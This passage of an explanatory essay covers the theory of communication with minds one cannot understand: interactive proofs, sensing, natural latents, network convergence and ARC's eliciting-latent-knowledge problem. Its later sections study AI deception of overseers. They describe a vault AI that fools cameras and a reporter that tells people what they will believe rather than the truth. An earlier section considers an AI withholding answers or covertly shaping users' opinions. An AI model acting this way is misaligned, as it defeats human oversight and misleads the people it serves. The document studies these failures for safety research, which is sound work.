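For problems outside PSPACE, however, Juba and Sudan proved that every user strategy fails with some helpful server, provided the range of possible languages is wide enough. A user without a reliable check will accept a wrong answer from some server on some problem. To construct the helpful server, they modified that one to answer correctly whenever a message starts with a particular string of zeros, longer than any message this user sends. The modified server is helpful because a user that sent the zeros would get correct answers. But the original user never sends them, so it still accepts the wrong answer.

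Juba and Sudan's user can get answers to the problems in PSPACE and no others, which is also the limit for interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, the two sides understand each other, but the verifier doesn't trust the prover. Juba and Sudan's user has no particular reason to distrust the server, but because it doesn't understand the server, it can't tell a misunderstanding from a correct reply and needs the same protection as a user facing a liar.

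Their second case is closer to real systems. The server is not all-powerful, but it can solve some of the problems, perhaps because it has picked up useful knowledge over the years. Its answers come with short evidence that the user can check, such as two factors that show a number is not prime. Here too, the user can find a way to translate questions and evidence by trying the possibilities. The user can confirm a "yes" by checking the evidence but has no way to confirm a "no".

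Neither case requires the user to learn the server's language. According to the paper, no one should conclude from success that the user has learned it. The user has a program that gets checked answers from the server, but may still have "left" and "right" swapped.

### Sensing

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended this from hard calculations to goals in general. It added a third party, the environment, to the user and the server, and a referee who judges from the environment's state whether the user has achieved the goal. The server no longer has to be more powerful than the user, since even a weak computer such as a printer can help by putting ink on paper.

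The user needs sensing, a signal of its own that tracks the referee's verdict. Sensing should be safe, meaning that it does not indicate success when the goal has failed, which rules out a light that is always green. It should also be viable, meaning that the user can act in some way that makes it indicate success, which rules out a light that is always red. Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* gives the example of a user who directs warehouse robots from a distance. If a shelf blocks the camera, the sensing may miss a successful delivery. That is acceptable as long as the user can correct the error, such as by having another robot report that the package has arrived.

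Goldreich and his co-authors illustrate the need for sensing with two printers. One prints each bit it receives, and the other prints the opposite bit. A user that cannot see the pages has no strategy that works with both. If the user learns after each page whether the page came out right, the user can start with one format and switch after the first mistake.

Their central theorem generalises this. Suppose each server in a group can help at least one user whose sensing is safe with the whole group. Then, under mild technical conditions, a single strategy succeeds with every server in the group. It tries possibilities and drops each one that sensing shows to be failing. Juba's survey adds that for tasks with a definite end, sensing is necessary as well as sufficient. For endless series of tasks, sensing is not always necessary, because in this theory a series counts as successful as long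 as the number of failures is finite.

In these terms, honey-hunters have safe and viable sensing for nests. Honeyguides have it for wax, but not for whether a hunter is pretending he hasn't seen a nest.

### The cost of trying everything

The theorems guarantee that the user will find an interpreter, but the search can take too long to be practical. If the shortest description of a working interpreter takes 20 bits (20 zeros and ones), there are 2²⁰ candidates of that length, about a million. At 40 bits there are about a trillion. A user that tries one candidate a second needs 12 days for the million and about 35,000 years for the trillion. Even at a million candidates a second, the trillion takes almost two weeks, and each additional bit doubles the time. An interpreter as long as this paragraph would take several thousand bits.

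Juba and Sudan could still call their user efficient because this extra time depends on the server and not on the problem. For a fixed server it is a constant, so it doesn't affect how running time grows with the size of the problem, though it still lengthens the actual wait.

No cleverer strategy avoids this delay in general. Imagine a group of servers, each with a different 40-bit password, that ignore any message that doesn't begin with their own password. A wrong guess gets no reply, so the user learns only that the guess was wrong. Each server is still helpful, since a user who knew its password could use it. A strategy that works with all of them must therefore be slow with most of them.

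Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, responded to this problem by asking why a server would have a password. If its designers want to keep strangers out, they intend the search to be long. But printers that use the PostScript format expect a file to begin with "%!PS-Adobe". Those ten characters are effectively an 80-bit password for a user who guesses blindly, though anyone familiar with printers would try them early.

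The paper describes such familiarity with probabilities. The server's beliefs are a distribution *Q* over the user programs that it is meant to serve. The user's beliefs are a distribution *P* over the programs that it thinks a typical server is meant to serve. The agreement between them is

α = Σ min{*P*(ω), *Q*(ω)},

where the sum runs over all user programs ω. Agreement is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no program in common. Instead of working through a list, the user draws programs at random from *P* and tests each one with an interactive proof as before.

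Suppose there are a trillion possible programs, and the server's designers had a thousand of them in mind, all equally likely. The user considers a million equally likely, including those thousand. Each of the thousand adds one millionth to the sum, so α is one in a thousand, and the user needs about a thousand draws to find a suitable program. The theorem's guarantee is weaker, because some of the programs the server is meant to serve may be slow and the user has to allow for that. The running time grows roughly with the time an intended user would need multiplied by the square of 1/α, which is a million here and still far less than a trillion.

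A user can split its probability equally between two ideas of what is natural, and this slows it down only by a constant factor. Coming up with a good idea is harder, and Juba and Sudan admitted that finding compatible beliefs seems as difficult as saying what makes a language natural, which people disagree about. Two years later Juba wrote that nobody knew how to design servers that work well with natural families of users for nontrivial goals. He thought richer feedback might help, such as "off by three" instead of "wrong", and cited a case in which it makes the search exponentially faster.

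Language models learned from human writing, and this shared background let people talk to them without searching through a trillion interpreters. In this theory's terms, agreement was high from the start. If a later system develops concepts that people lack, agreement could be high for everyday requests but close to zero for the reasoning behind the system's answers.

### What the guarantee covers

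The safety half of the theorem holds even if the server is hostile, because the interactive proof still gives it only a tiny chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. Goldreich and colleagues proved that, under a strong definition of safety, sensing that is safe with all helpful servers is safe with every server, including hostile ones. The argument uses the trick with the zeros again. For any hostile server, there is a technically helpful server that behaves the same way towards users who do not know the right prefix, so sensing that is safe with all helpful servers must also be safe with the hostile one.

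But an unhelpful server can withhold the answer, leaving the user with only brute force, which is useless for hard problems. An AI trying to keep people from learning something could therefore refuse or talk nonsense, and they might be unable to tell whether it was doing so or they just hadn't found the right interpreter yet.

The guarantee also covers only the goal the user set. Suppose a delivery company asks an AI for the cheapest set of routes and receives the correct answer with a valid proof. The company can't tell from the proof whether the AI also copied its customer list. In the original model, the user's only output is yes or no, and the user is a fixed program that the server's messages cannot rewrite. People are easier to influence, and someone who spends weeks trying out interpretations of a very persuasive system's messages may get a correct answer but also adopt opinions the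 system wanted them to have.

The theory does let the company add "and nothing bad happens" to the goal, since the referee may judge any aspect of the environment. The user then also needs sensing for bad events, such as the coolant leak in Yudkowsky's air conditioner.

Goldreich and colleagues write that false hypotheses about the server cause "only a bounded amount of damage". They measure damage by the number of errors and count every error equally, which is reasonable for printers, where an error spoils a page. The basic version of the theory also assumes that the user can still succeed from any state that earlier mistakes may have led to. With a system that can act in the world, one misunderstood instruction might make success impossible, so trying interpreters until one works would be a reckless way to learn its language.

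Goldreich and colleagues show that being able to reset the server helps the user, because a bad exchange then cannot affect later ones. A server with no memory is also easier to check, since it cannot adapt false answers to earlier questions. Developers can do this with language models by starting a fresh copy for each question, provided the copies cannot pass information to one another.

Interactive proofs also require a question with a formal definition that the user fully understands, such as whether a player can win at Hex. The question of whether people would approve of a plan after long reflection has no such definition, so an interactive proof can't answer it. For questions like that, the user needs the system to understand what people mean, a requirement that Juba and Sudan set aside.

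### Translating without a conversation

Some of these risks come from talking to the system at all, so a translator who only listens avoids them. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, studied this case with David Gruber, Adam Tauman Kalai and Orr Paradise in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022, with a conference version in 2023). Their motivating example was sperm whales. Nobody has a translated whale message, but researchers can collect many untranslated ones, and they know a lot about which English texts are plausible. They could therefore run every candidate translator on the whole collection and keep the one whose output is the most plausible English.

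A simplified example shows why this could work. Suppose each wrong translator has a 50% chance of turning a message into obvious nonsense, independently for each message. The first message eliminates about half of the wrong translators, and the second eliminates about half of the rest. If there are a trillion wrong translators, about one is left after 40 messages, and the chance that any are left after 60 is about one in a million. The amount of text needed grows with the length of the translator's description, not with the number of candidates. But the computing time can grow with the number of candidates, because in the worst case someone still has to run all trillion.

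Goldwasser and her co-authors proved bounds for two simplified models of language and checked them on artificial data. In one model, the two languages describe networks of facts that partly overlap. In the other, the two sides need to share little more than a sense of what is nonsense. The error falls as the common ground grows. It also falls as the language becomes more complex, because a complex language gives a wrong translator more opportunities to produce nonsense. A species with only two calls, used equally often, would be very hard to translate this way, because swapping the calls' meanings might yield equally plausible texts. The researchers concluded that translating an animal's communication may be feasible if it is complex enough, but their results do not show that whale communication is that complex.

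An advanced AI would probably produce plenty of complex text, so it meets that condition more easily than a whale does. Common ground is more of a problem, because the method selects translations that sound plausible to people, and an accurate account of something people have no concept of may sound implausible. A physician in 1600 who used the method to translate a modern textbook about malaria might well reject the correct translation, in which a parasite too small to see causes the fever, in favor of one in which bad air causes it.

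## When one mind's concepts can be translated into another's

Finding an interpreter is much easier when the two sides already have something in common. Scientists and philosophers have long argued about how much minds that developed separately would share, usually using extraterrestrials as the example. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem that answers part of the question. Comparing neural networks that learned separately also gives some evidence.

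### Minsky's counting machines

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people could converse with any aliens who wanted to cooperate, because aliens and people would think in similar ways. He gave two reasons for expecting this similarity.

The first is economy. Every mind has limited space, time and materials, and some concepts help it manage them. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of them. An animal that did not group features into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. Minsky expected aliens to have concepts of objects, causes and goals for similar reasons.

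The second is what Minsky called sparseness. Some ideas are far simpler than anything else that does the same job, so a mind that tries simple ideas first will find them early. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow had listed Turing machines, minimal computers that each follow a short set of rules, starting with the simplest. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by making a string of symbols one symbol longer, over and over. Minsky argued that a different way to count would appear only much later in the list, so a growing mind would find ordinary counting first.

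No one can change arithmetic slightly. Suppose a civilisation leaves out the number 4 and says that 2 plus 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once it has made the rest of arithmetic consistent with this, the civilisation has only renamed the old numbers. If it instead treats 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 equals 0, and 4 plus 5 equals 3. Mathematicians use systems like this, but these systems don't work for ordinary counting.

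Minsky thought sparseness also helped with the worry that two people might mean different things by "green" and never notice. One meaning would probably be much more complicated than the other, so both people would have learned the simpler one. This is also a reply to Quine's rabbit parts. The argument does not require human brains, but it does depend on what is simple for the speaker. Minsky noted that standing on two feet feels easy to people only because complex machinery in the brain handles it, and that some aliens might find it astonishing.

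He called his arguments "very weak", and the experiment covers only a few thousand tiny machines in one notation. He expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas because they have many workable variants. He also conceded that communication might be impossible with aliens who had evolved far beyond people, since his reasons may apply only while a species is still concerned with things like survival and control of the physical world. This concession matters for AI because the hard case there is also a mind far beyond the human one.

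### Rescher's alien science

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher took the opposite view in a chapter of the same book, *Extraterrestrial Science*. He argued that science comes from an interaction between nature and the creatures that study it, so it depends partly on their bodies and societies. He thought we must presume that the science of remote aliens would be beyond our understanding, like the human science of the remote future. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), he rejected the argument that one world must lead to one science. Aliens would study the same world, but they could ask different questions about it and answer them with different concepts. Intelligent creatures in a dark ocean, for example, might know a great deal about currents and have no astronomy.

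Norman Swartz, another philosopher, gave examples from physics in *Beyond Experience* (2001). Students learn that Newton's mechanics rests on mass, length and time, but some nineteenth-century physicists defined mass in terms of length and time. Swartz thought aliens might predict falling bodies and planetary orbits without using any of the three. In the 1920s, physicists produced two versions of quantum mechanics that used different mathematics, one based on waves and one on matrices. A civilisation that had invented only one of these kinds of mathematics might not recognise the other as mathematics.

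Jennifer Whyte extends the doubt to whole numbers in *Mathematical SETIbacks*. In 1974, astronomers at the Arecibo radio observatory sent 1,679 binary digits into space. That number is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, and a receiver who noticed this could arrange the digits in 73 rows of 23 to see a picture. Whyte argues that if the definition of "prime number" ever left open how to apply it to new cases, the concept could have developed differently. Aliens could then have a concept of prime numbers and still fail to decode the message. Decoding it is probably easier than this suggests, since a receiver could try different row lengths until the digits filled a rectangle.

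These are good reasons to doubt that aliens could understand a radio message with no other help, but weaker reasons to think that translation is impossible. Physicists soon showed that wave and matrix mechanics make the same predictions, and they now convert one into the other. The definition of mass in terms of length and time is also a translation. To show that an alien science is out of reach, Rescher would need to find a concept in it that no combination of human concepts could recover, and a different starting point is not enough to show that. The physicist Daniel Whiteson continues the dispute in *Do aliens do physics?* (2026), suggesting that even time and causality might be understood differently elsewhere, and that aliens might build technology without having theories at all.

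### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The modern form of Minsky's side is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth divided into two claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system, and these summaries are the concepts people typically use. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its temperature is enough to predict what a thermometer in it will show. The second claim is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same summaries.

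Minsky looked for shared ideas among simple programs, whereas Wentworth looks for them in the environment. Wentworth's version would also cover a concept such as "dog", which no short program defines but which summarises a lot of what dogs have in common. He has been more confident that the things people care about are natural in this sense than that human values are.

*Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's programme by other researchers, separates the hypothesis that different minds converge on similar concepts from a second hypothesis, that these concepts are mathematically redundant information, meaning information that many parts of a system carry at once. Minds could converge on similar concepts even if this mathematical description is wrong.

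### The theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, used redundant information to work out when translation is certain to be possible. They imagined two observers, Alice and Bob, who look at the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. These could be the left and right ends of a long sealed tank of gas. Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about what they will observe, but explain their observations with different latent variables, which are quantities they do not observe directly. Alice uses temperature and does not know what Bob uses.

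She wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. This can hold in only one direction. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) mention in *Xeno-Interpretability* that Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue. Either word translates into English as "blue", but "blue" alone isn't enough to determine which Russian word to use.

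Two properties matter. The first is mediation. A variable Λ mediates between the two parts if it explains everything that connects them, so that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Temperature approximately does this for the tank. You can predict the right end of the tank from the left only because both have the same temperature. Collisions scramble all other information about the molecules long before it could travel from one end to the other.

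The second property is redundancy. A variable is redundant if each part alone is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature has this property too, since a thermometer at either end gives the same reading. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. Other variables have only one of them:

| Variable | The two parts | Explains the whole connection? | Can be read from either part alone? |
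| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | Distant regions of a gas | Almost | Almost |
| Which card is missing | A 51-card deck before and after thorough shuffling | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a patient has flu | The patient's fever and cough | Roughly | No |
| Which side came up more often | Two batches of 1,000 flips of a bent coin | No | Almost always |

The theorem assumes that Bob's variable, whatever it is, mediates between the two parts. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it must then be a function of Bob's. Suppose instead that some value of Bob's variable left open whether the gas was at 20 or 30 degrees. Because his variable mediates, the two ends would be independent given that value, so the left end could be at 20 degrees while the right end was at 30. Alice's model rules this out, and Bob's must too, because it makes the same predictions. His variable must therefore determine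 the temperature. In general, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal and are independent given Bob's variable, which is possible only if neither varies once the value of his variable is known.

If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, the same argument works in the other direction. Each variable then determines the other, so the two contain the same information under different labels, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

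### Why no weaker condition is enough

The argument from Bob's variable to Alice's used only one property of hers, redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell show that no weaker property gives Alice the same guarantee unless she knows more about Bob, because he may use any variable that mediates. For example, he could use the complete state of the left end of the tank. This mediates trivially, since looking at the left end again would add nothing to his predictions about the right end. Alice's variable is then a function of his only if the left end alone determines it. Bob could also use the complete state of the right end, so the right end alone must determine it too, and these two requirements together are redundancy.

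This half of the proof relies on Bob explaining one end of a tank by memorising every molecule at the other. No real mind could think this way about most things. If Alice could assume that Bob has a limited memory, more of her concepts might be guaranteed to translate into his. Wentworth and Lorell claim that their conditions are the most general only when there are no further constraints.

Limited memory is also one of Wentworth and Lorell's two reasons to expect that real minds will often use natural latents. Bob's list of molecules contains the temperature, but also a huge amount of detail that doesn't help predict the other end. The natural latent is the smallest variable that contains all the information one part gives about the other, so a system that can store or transmit only limited information should tend to keep it and drop the rest. This is a more precise form of Minsky's argument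 from economy. The other reason is reliability. The natural latent is also the largest variable that each part determines on its own, so a system that must not depend on any single input, such as one thermometer that might break, should tend to keep track of it. They offer both reasons as intuitions and do not prove them.

### Two batches of a thousand flips

Real variables are rarely exactly redundant or mediating, so the theorem has to allow for error. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin.

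In their example, Carol has a coin that may be bent, and she considers every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree. They are likely to differ only if the coin is close to fair, when one batch might have 507 heads and the other 494.

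Someone who saw only the second batch would therefore have little doubt about the result of the first. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain on average. A rough check gives nearly the same number. A thousand flips show the bias to within about 0.03, so the result is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That covers 6% of the possible biases, and the uncertainty in those cases is about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

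Suppose Bob thinks in terms of the coin's exact bias and Carol only in terms of "mostly heads" and "mostly tails". Bob's variable mediates perfectly, since the flips are independent once the bias is known. By the theorem, the uncertainty his variable leaves about Carol's is at most the mediation error, which is zero, plus twice the redundancy error, for a total of about 0.12 bits. Bob can therefore nearly always work out what Carol would say.

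Carol can't do the same for Bob, because "mostly heads" could mean 60% heads or 90%. It also doesn't mediate between the batches, since even given that label, a first batch with 900 heads is good evidence that the second will have about 900 too. The coin's bias is close to a natural latent because each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it, but this works only because the batches are large. A single flip gives almost no information about the bias, so whether a variable is natural depends on how the observers divide up what they see.

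Wentworth and Lorell had written an earlier version of the paper about a year before, which they described as mediocre in a post with the same title. That version dealt with variables that could stay partly random even when all the observations were known, and its guarantees were weaker. They have since proved that whenever a natural latent of this kind exists, one without the randomness also exists.

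### Where the guarantee stops

Many situations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts share some feature that always matches, like the missing card, and are otherwise unrelated. Flu roughly explains why fever and cough occur together, but neither symptom alone shows that a patient has it. Another mind could explain the same symptoms with categories that only partly overlap with flu. Better instruments can change this. If the two parts are blood samples, each enough to identify the virus, infection with that virus is close to a natural latent. It is less clear what the equivalent of a blood sample would be for a concept like fairness.

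Some concepts also concern how things fit together. A commenter under an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, asked how the theory handles information present only in a combination of parts. For example, neither a key nor a lock alone shows whether the key fits the lock. One answer is to choose different parts, such as two attempts to open the door. Each attempt would reveal whether the key fits, so the concept is natural over the attempts. Alice and Bob then have to agree on that division into parts before the theorem applies.

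The two minds must also make the same predictions about the two parts in question. A far more capable AI would often predict better than people do, but this condition can still hold if the AI is much better at everything else. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of gravity. Einstein's theory had to reproduce Newton's predictions wherever Newton's were right, and a Newtonian who used natural latents there could have known in advance that the concepts would carry over to the new theory. Where the old predictions were wrong, the theorem gives no guarantee. It is therefore most useful for everyday concepts such as temperature and dogs, and least useful where an AI knows something that people do not.

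The direction of translation also matters. When people instruct an AI, they are in Alice's position and the AI is in Bob's. If "dog" is a natural latent and the other conditions hold, it is a function of the AI's variables, however alien they are. This answers the pessimistic premise that human concepts might have no faithful translation, but only for natural concepts.

When people try to follow an AI's reasoning, the AI is Alice and they are Bob. The theorem covers only those of its concepts that are natural latents, and it also requires that people's own variables fully explain the observations. Often they don't. "Bad air", for example, did not fully explain who caught malaria, so nothing in the theorem implies that the physician of 1600 could have worked out "parasite" from the concepts available at the time. (A later section discusses attempts to find words for concepts of this kind.)

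Even where a translation must exist, it may be too hard to find. The product of two large prime numbers determines the two primes, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them if each has several hundred digits. Similarly, Bob's variable could be the entire internal state of a network, made up of billions of numbers, and the function that extracts "dog" from them could be very complicated. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle. Two speakers would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes.

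### What separately trained networks have in common

Wentworth and Lorell think minds converge a good deal in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers find many recognisable concepts inside neural networks. Engineers can merge parts of different networks into something that works. None of this is strong evidence about very different minds, because babies have the same kind of brain as their parents, and the networks that engineers merge often started as copies of one original.

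Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that as networks become more capable, they tend towards one shared statistical picture of reality, even when trained on different tasks and kinds of data, such as images and text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a single underlying reality.

Researchers can test whether two networks organise concepts similarly by giving both the same items and comparing which ones each network represents as similar. For example, they can check whether both networks represent a wolf as close to a dog and far from a teapot. They can't compare the numbers inside the networks directly, because each network arranges its numbers in its own way. The comparison of similarities can be global, covering the whole arrangement of items, or local, covering only which items are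 nearest neighbours.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the measures of similarity for the size of the networks, because a high score may otherwise partly reflect size. According to Pierucci and colleagues' summary, the evidence for global convergence became substantially weaker, but the agreement about neighbours remained. The networks are rather like two hand-drawn maps of a city that show the same shops next to each other but lay out the districts differently. Gröger, Wen and Brbić call their alternative the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

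This is some help for translation. Someone could convey a concept to such a network by pointing to examples and relying on it to find similar ones. It would be riskier to extrapolate to cases far from familiar ones, such as from what the network treats as harm in everyday life to what it would treat as harm in a situation nobody has seen. Agreement about neighbours is also much weaker than the theorem's guarantee that one variable determines another.

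Networks that agree with each other may not agree with people. One idea in the literature, which Pierucci and colleagues call the Universal Representation Hypothesis, is that features shared by separate networks are especially likely to match the responses of human brains, while features peculiar to one network may not. If this is right, convergence between networks is some evidence of convergence with people. But a feature can match brain activity without matching a concept, because the visual system does a great deal that people can't describe and don't use in deliberate thought.

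Pierucci and colleagues also note that two networks could converge on a distinction that people have no adequate way to describe. For example, two networks trained on the same hospital's X-rays might both detect a faint texture that predicts disease but that no radiologist has ever noticed. The networks would agree perfectly, but the radiologists still wouldn't know what the networks had detected.

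Today's networks learn from text that people wrote and photographs whose subjects people chose. Two networks might therefore both separate dogs from wolves because that division is natural in the world, or because the people who wrote the captions made it. Either way, the shared concept helps us communicate with current systems. But only the first explanation supports the natural abstraction hypothesis or gives much reason to expect that a system would keep human concepts if it learned mainly from its own experiments.

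## The diamond in the vault: asking an AI what it knows

Even where one mind's concepts can be translated into another's, someone still has to find the translation. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Paul Christiano founded, framed this as a training problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could get an AI to truthfully answer simple questions about things it has worked out but people can't see. They call this knowledge latent because it shapes the AI's predictions without appearing in its output.

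### The vault

The example is a vault that protects a diamond. The building is full of sensors and machinery that could stop very skilled robbers, but the owner doesn't know how to operate it all and can only watch the room through a camera, so she has an AI run the vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part searches through many sequences of actions for one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

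People can follow a simple action such as closing a door, but they can't follow a long series of machine movements and have to judge it by the predicted video alone. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake then gets as good a rating as one that stops the robber. Because the search selects plans by how the video looks, this can happen even if the AI isn't hostile.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors expect that a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera, and they don't want owners to be in an arms race with their own security systems. They would rather use what the predictor already knows. If it correctly predicts that the video will still show a diamond after a thief puts a screen in front of the lens, something in its calculations must represent the screen. With a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?",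 the owner could reject any plan for which the answer was no, even if she didn't understand the plan.

### Two reporters

To get such answers, the developers add a component called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on situations where people are sure what happened, for example because a weak AI was running the vault and any tampering was clumsy. They hope the reporter will learn to answer honestly and keep doing so when people are unsure what happened.

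To see what else it might learn, Christiano and colleagues model both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows for which ones depend directly on which others and probabilities for how they do so. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. At least two reporters would do equally well in training:

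- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The table shows their answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" in five situations.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
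| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after hanging a crooked photo over the lens | The photo and its edges | No | No | Yes |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect copy | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes | No |
| The diamond is safe, but the camera shows false footage | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |

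The reporters disagree only in the last two situations, where people are wrong about what happened. Developers can't use those situations to teach honesty because they don't know the right label. If they include one by mistake, with the label people believe, training penalises the direct translator for being right. If they keep every such mistake out, both reporters have a perfect record, and nothing in the data determines which of them gradient descent will find. (Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors.)

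People also can't settle the matter by asking the model. The Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines someone asking such a model whether it is now completely honest. The model calculates what the person is most likely to believe and answers yes. Wentworth's quantum-field AI, which gave whatever answer the examiner would mark correct, was also a human simulator.

### Better labels

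ARC studied possible solutions through a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a conceivable AI on which that method would fail. One coherent failure is enough to reject the proposal, even if it is unlikely. Christiano and his co-authors chose this strict standard because they fear that methods which work on human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with little warning. Their counterexamples therefore show how a method could fail, but give little idea of how often it would.

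One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that would fool an observer, and label the results. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks of only numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong and believes the video. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, and training penalises it. The breaker replies with a simulator that reasons more thoroughly than the observer and checks all 100 flaws. This simulator matches the operator's labels, but it fails if the vault AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

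People could learn more about transistors with the help of other AI systems. Christiano and his co-authors assume, for the sake of argument, that these helpers are competent and honest. Their concern is cost. It may be much cheaper to train a network that predicts how proteins fold than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds that way. If other subjects are like this, the vault AI will know things that people have not had time to learn, and the reporter can simulate the best-informed human that the budget allows. ARC wants a solution that adds little to the cost of training the AI, because otherwise somebody would probably build the cheaper and more dangerous version without it.

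### Penalties on how the reporter works

Developers could instead penalise the reporter for internal features they expect a human simulator to have. Complexity is an obvious candidate, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, whereas a direct translator only needs to specify where to find each human concept in the predictor.

Penalising a reporter's complexity works if the predictor is small. Suppose the human simulator takes a billion numbers to describe and the direct translator takes a hundred million. The penalty then favours the translator. But the translator may grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the people it simulates. If a much larger predictor needs a translator of ten billion numbers, the same penalty favours the simulator. This could happen even with a reporter that answers a single question, such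 as how many people are in the room, if the predictor represents the world as physical fields and many layers of abstraction separate a field from a person.

A penalty on computation is more promising. The human simulator has to reason through everything a person might infer from the video, while the direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. That advantage could grow as the predictor grows. But the simulator only has to do well on the training questions, which may not require much reasoning. Very difficult questions, such as what an encrypted message says, could be too hard for both reporters and so favour neither. Christiano and his co-authors could not rule out that someone will find questions that are hard enough for the simulator and easy enough for the translator.

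They also considered penalizing the reporter for all the predictor's calculations that it relies on. The predictor calculates that a thief takes the diamond before it calculates whether the video will reveal the theft, so an honest reporter could stop reading earlier than one that reports what people will believe. In the counterexample, the thief tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal. Once the tampering has worked, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as either question is settled is faster than the honest one, and it calls the diamond safe even if the thief then takes it.

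The third kind of penalty is for inconsistency. People could compare the reporter's answers across situations, such as two nearly identical break-ins of which only one leaves visible traces. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the break-in with traces, it is probably simulating people. The idea resembles interactive proofs, where a verifier can check many more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. The reporter has no information about which other situations people will compare its answer with, so answering truthfully might be the easiest way to stay consistent.

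But a dishonest reporter might learn to tell stories that pass every check people can think of. How hard this is depends mostly on the people, so it need not get harder as the predictor grows, while direct translation may well get harder. Christiano and his co-authors call this argument "very far from watertight", and they do not rule out a consistency check that would beat the human simulator.

Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* then invited outsiders to try the problem, which was still unsolved in the worst case, with a counterexample to every strategy so far. Some later proposals tested whether a reporter was useful for predicting people in other tasks, as a human simulator should be. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, an obfuscated human simulator. It contains the same model of people in scrambled form but does badly on the extra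 tasks, and unscrambling that model may be harder than training a new one.

### When nothing corresponds to "diamond"

In these examples, something in the predictor corresponds fairly simply to a diamond. ARC's hardest case drops this assumption. It arises from the most ambitious proposal for better labels, in which developers use gradient descent to search directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would let them predict best, instead of having people learn what the AI knows through science. People who adopted those changes would know about as much as the vault AI.

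But the best model might have no variable for diamonds or robbers. Its users could then predict every pixel of the video without knowing whether someone had robbed them. Or the model might keep a variable labelled "diamond" whose meaning had changed, which is worse if nobody notices.

Ontology identification is the task of matching such a model to human concepts. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes learning a map between the AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Christiano and his co-authors distinguish several kinds of mismatch. An AI might think in atoms or vibrating strings where people think in solid objects, though they consider this unlikely and probably among the easier cases to translate. An AI might also make long-range predictions about society from principles that never mention what any individual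 believes or wants.

They worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI relies on habits and correlations that people would not recognise as concepts. They also find it plausible that networks think mostly in human concepts that researchers have not yet found. They estimate that ontology identification makes up 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty.

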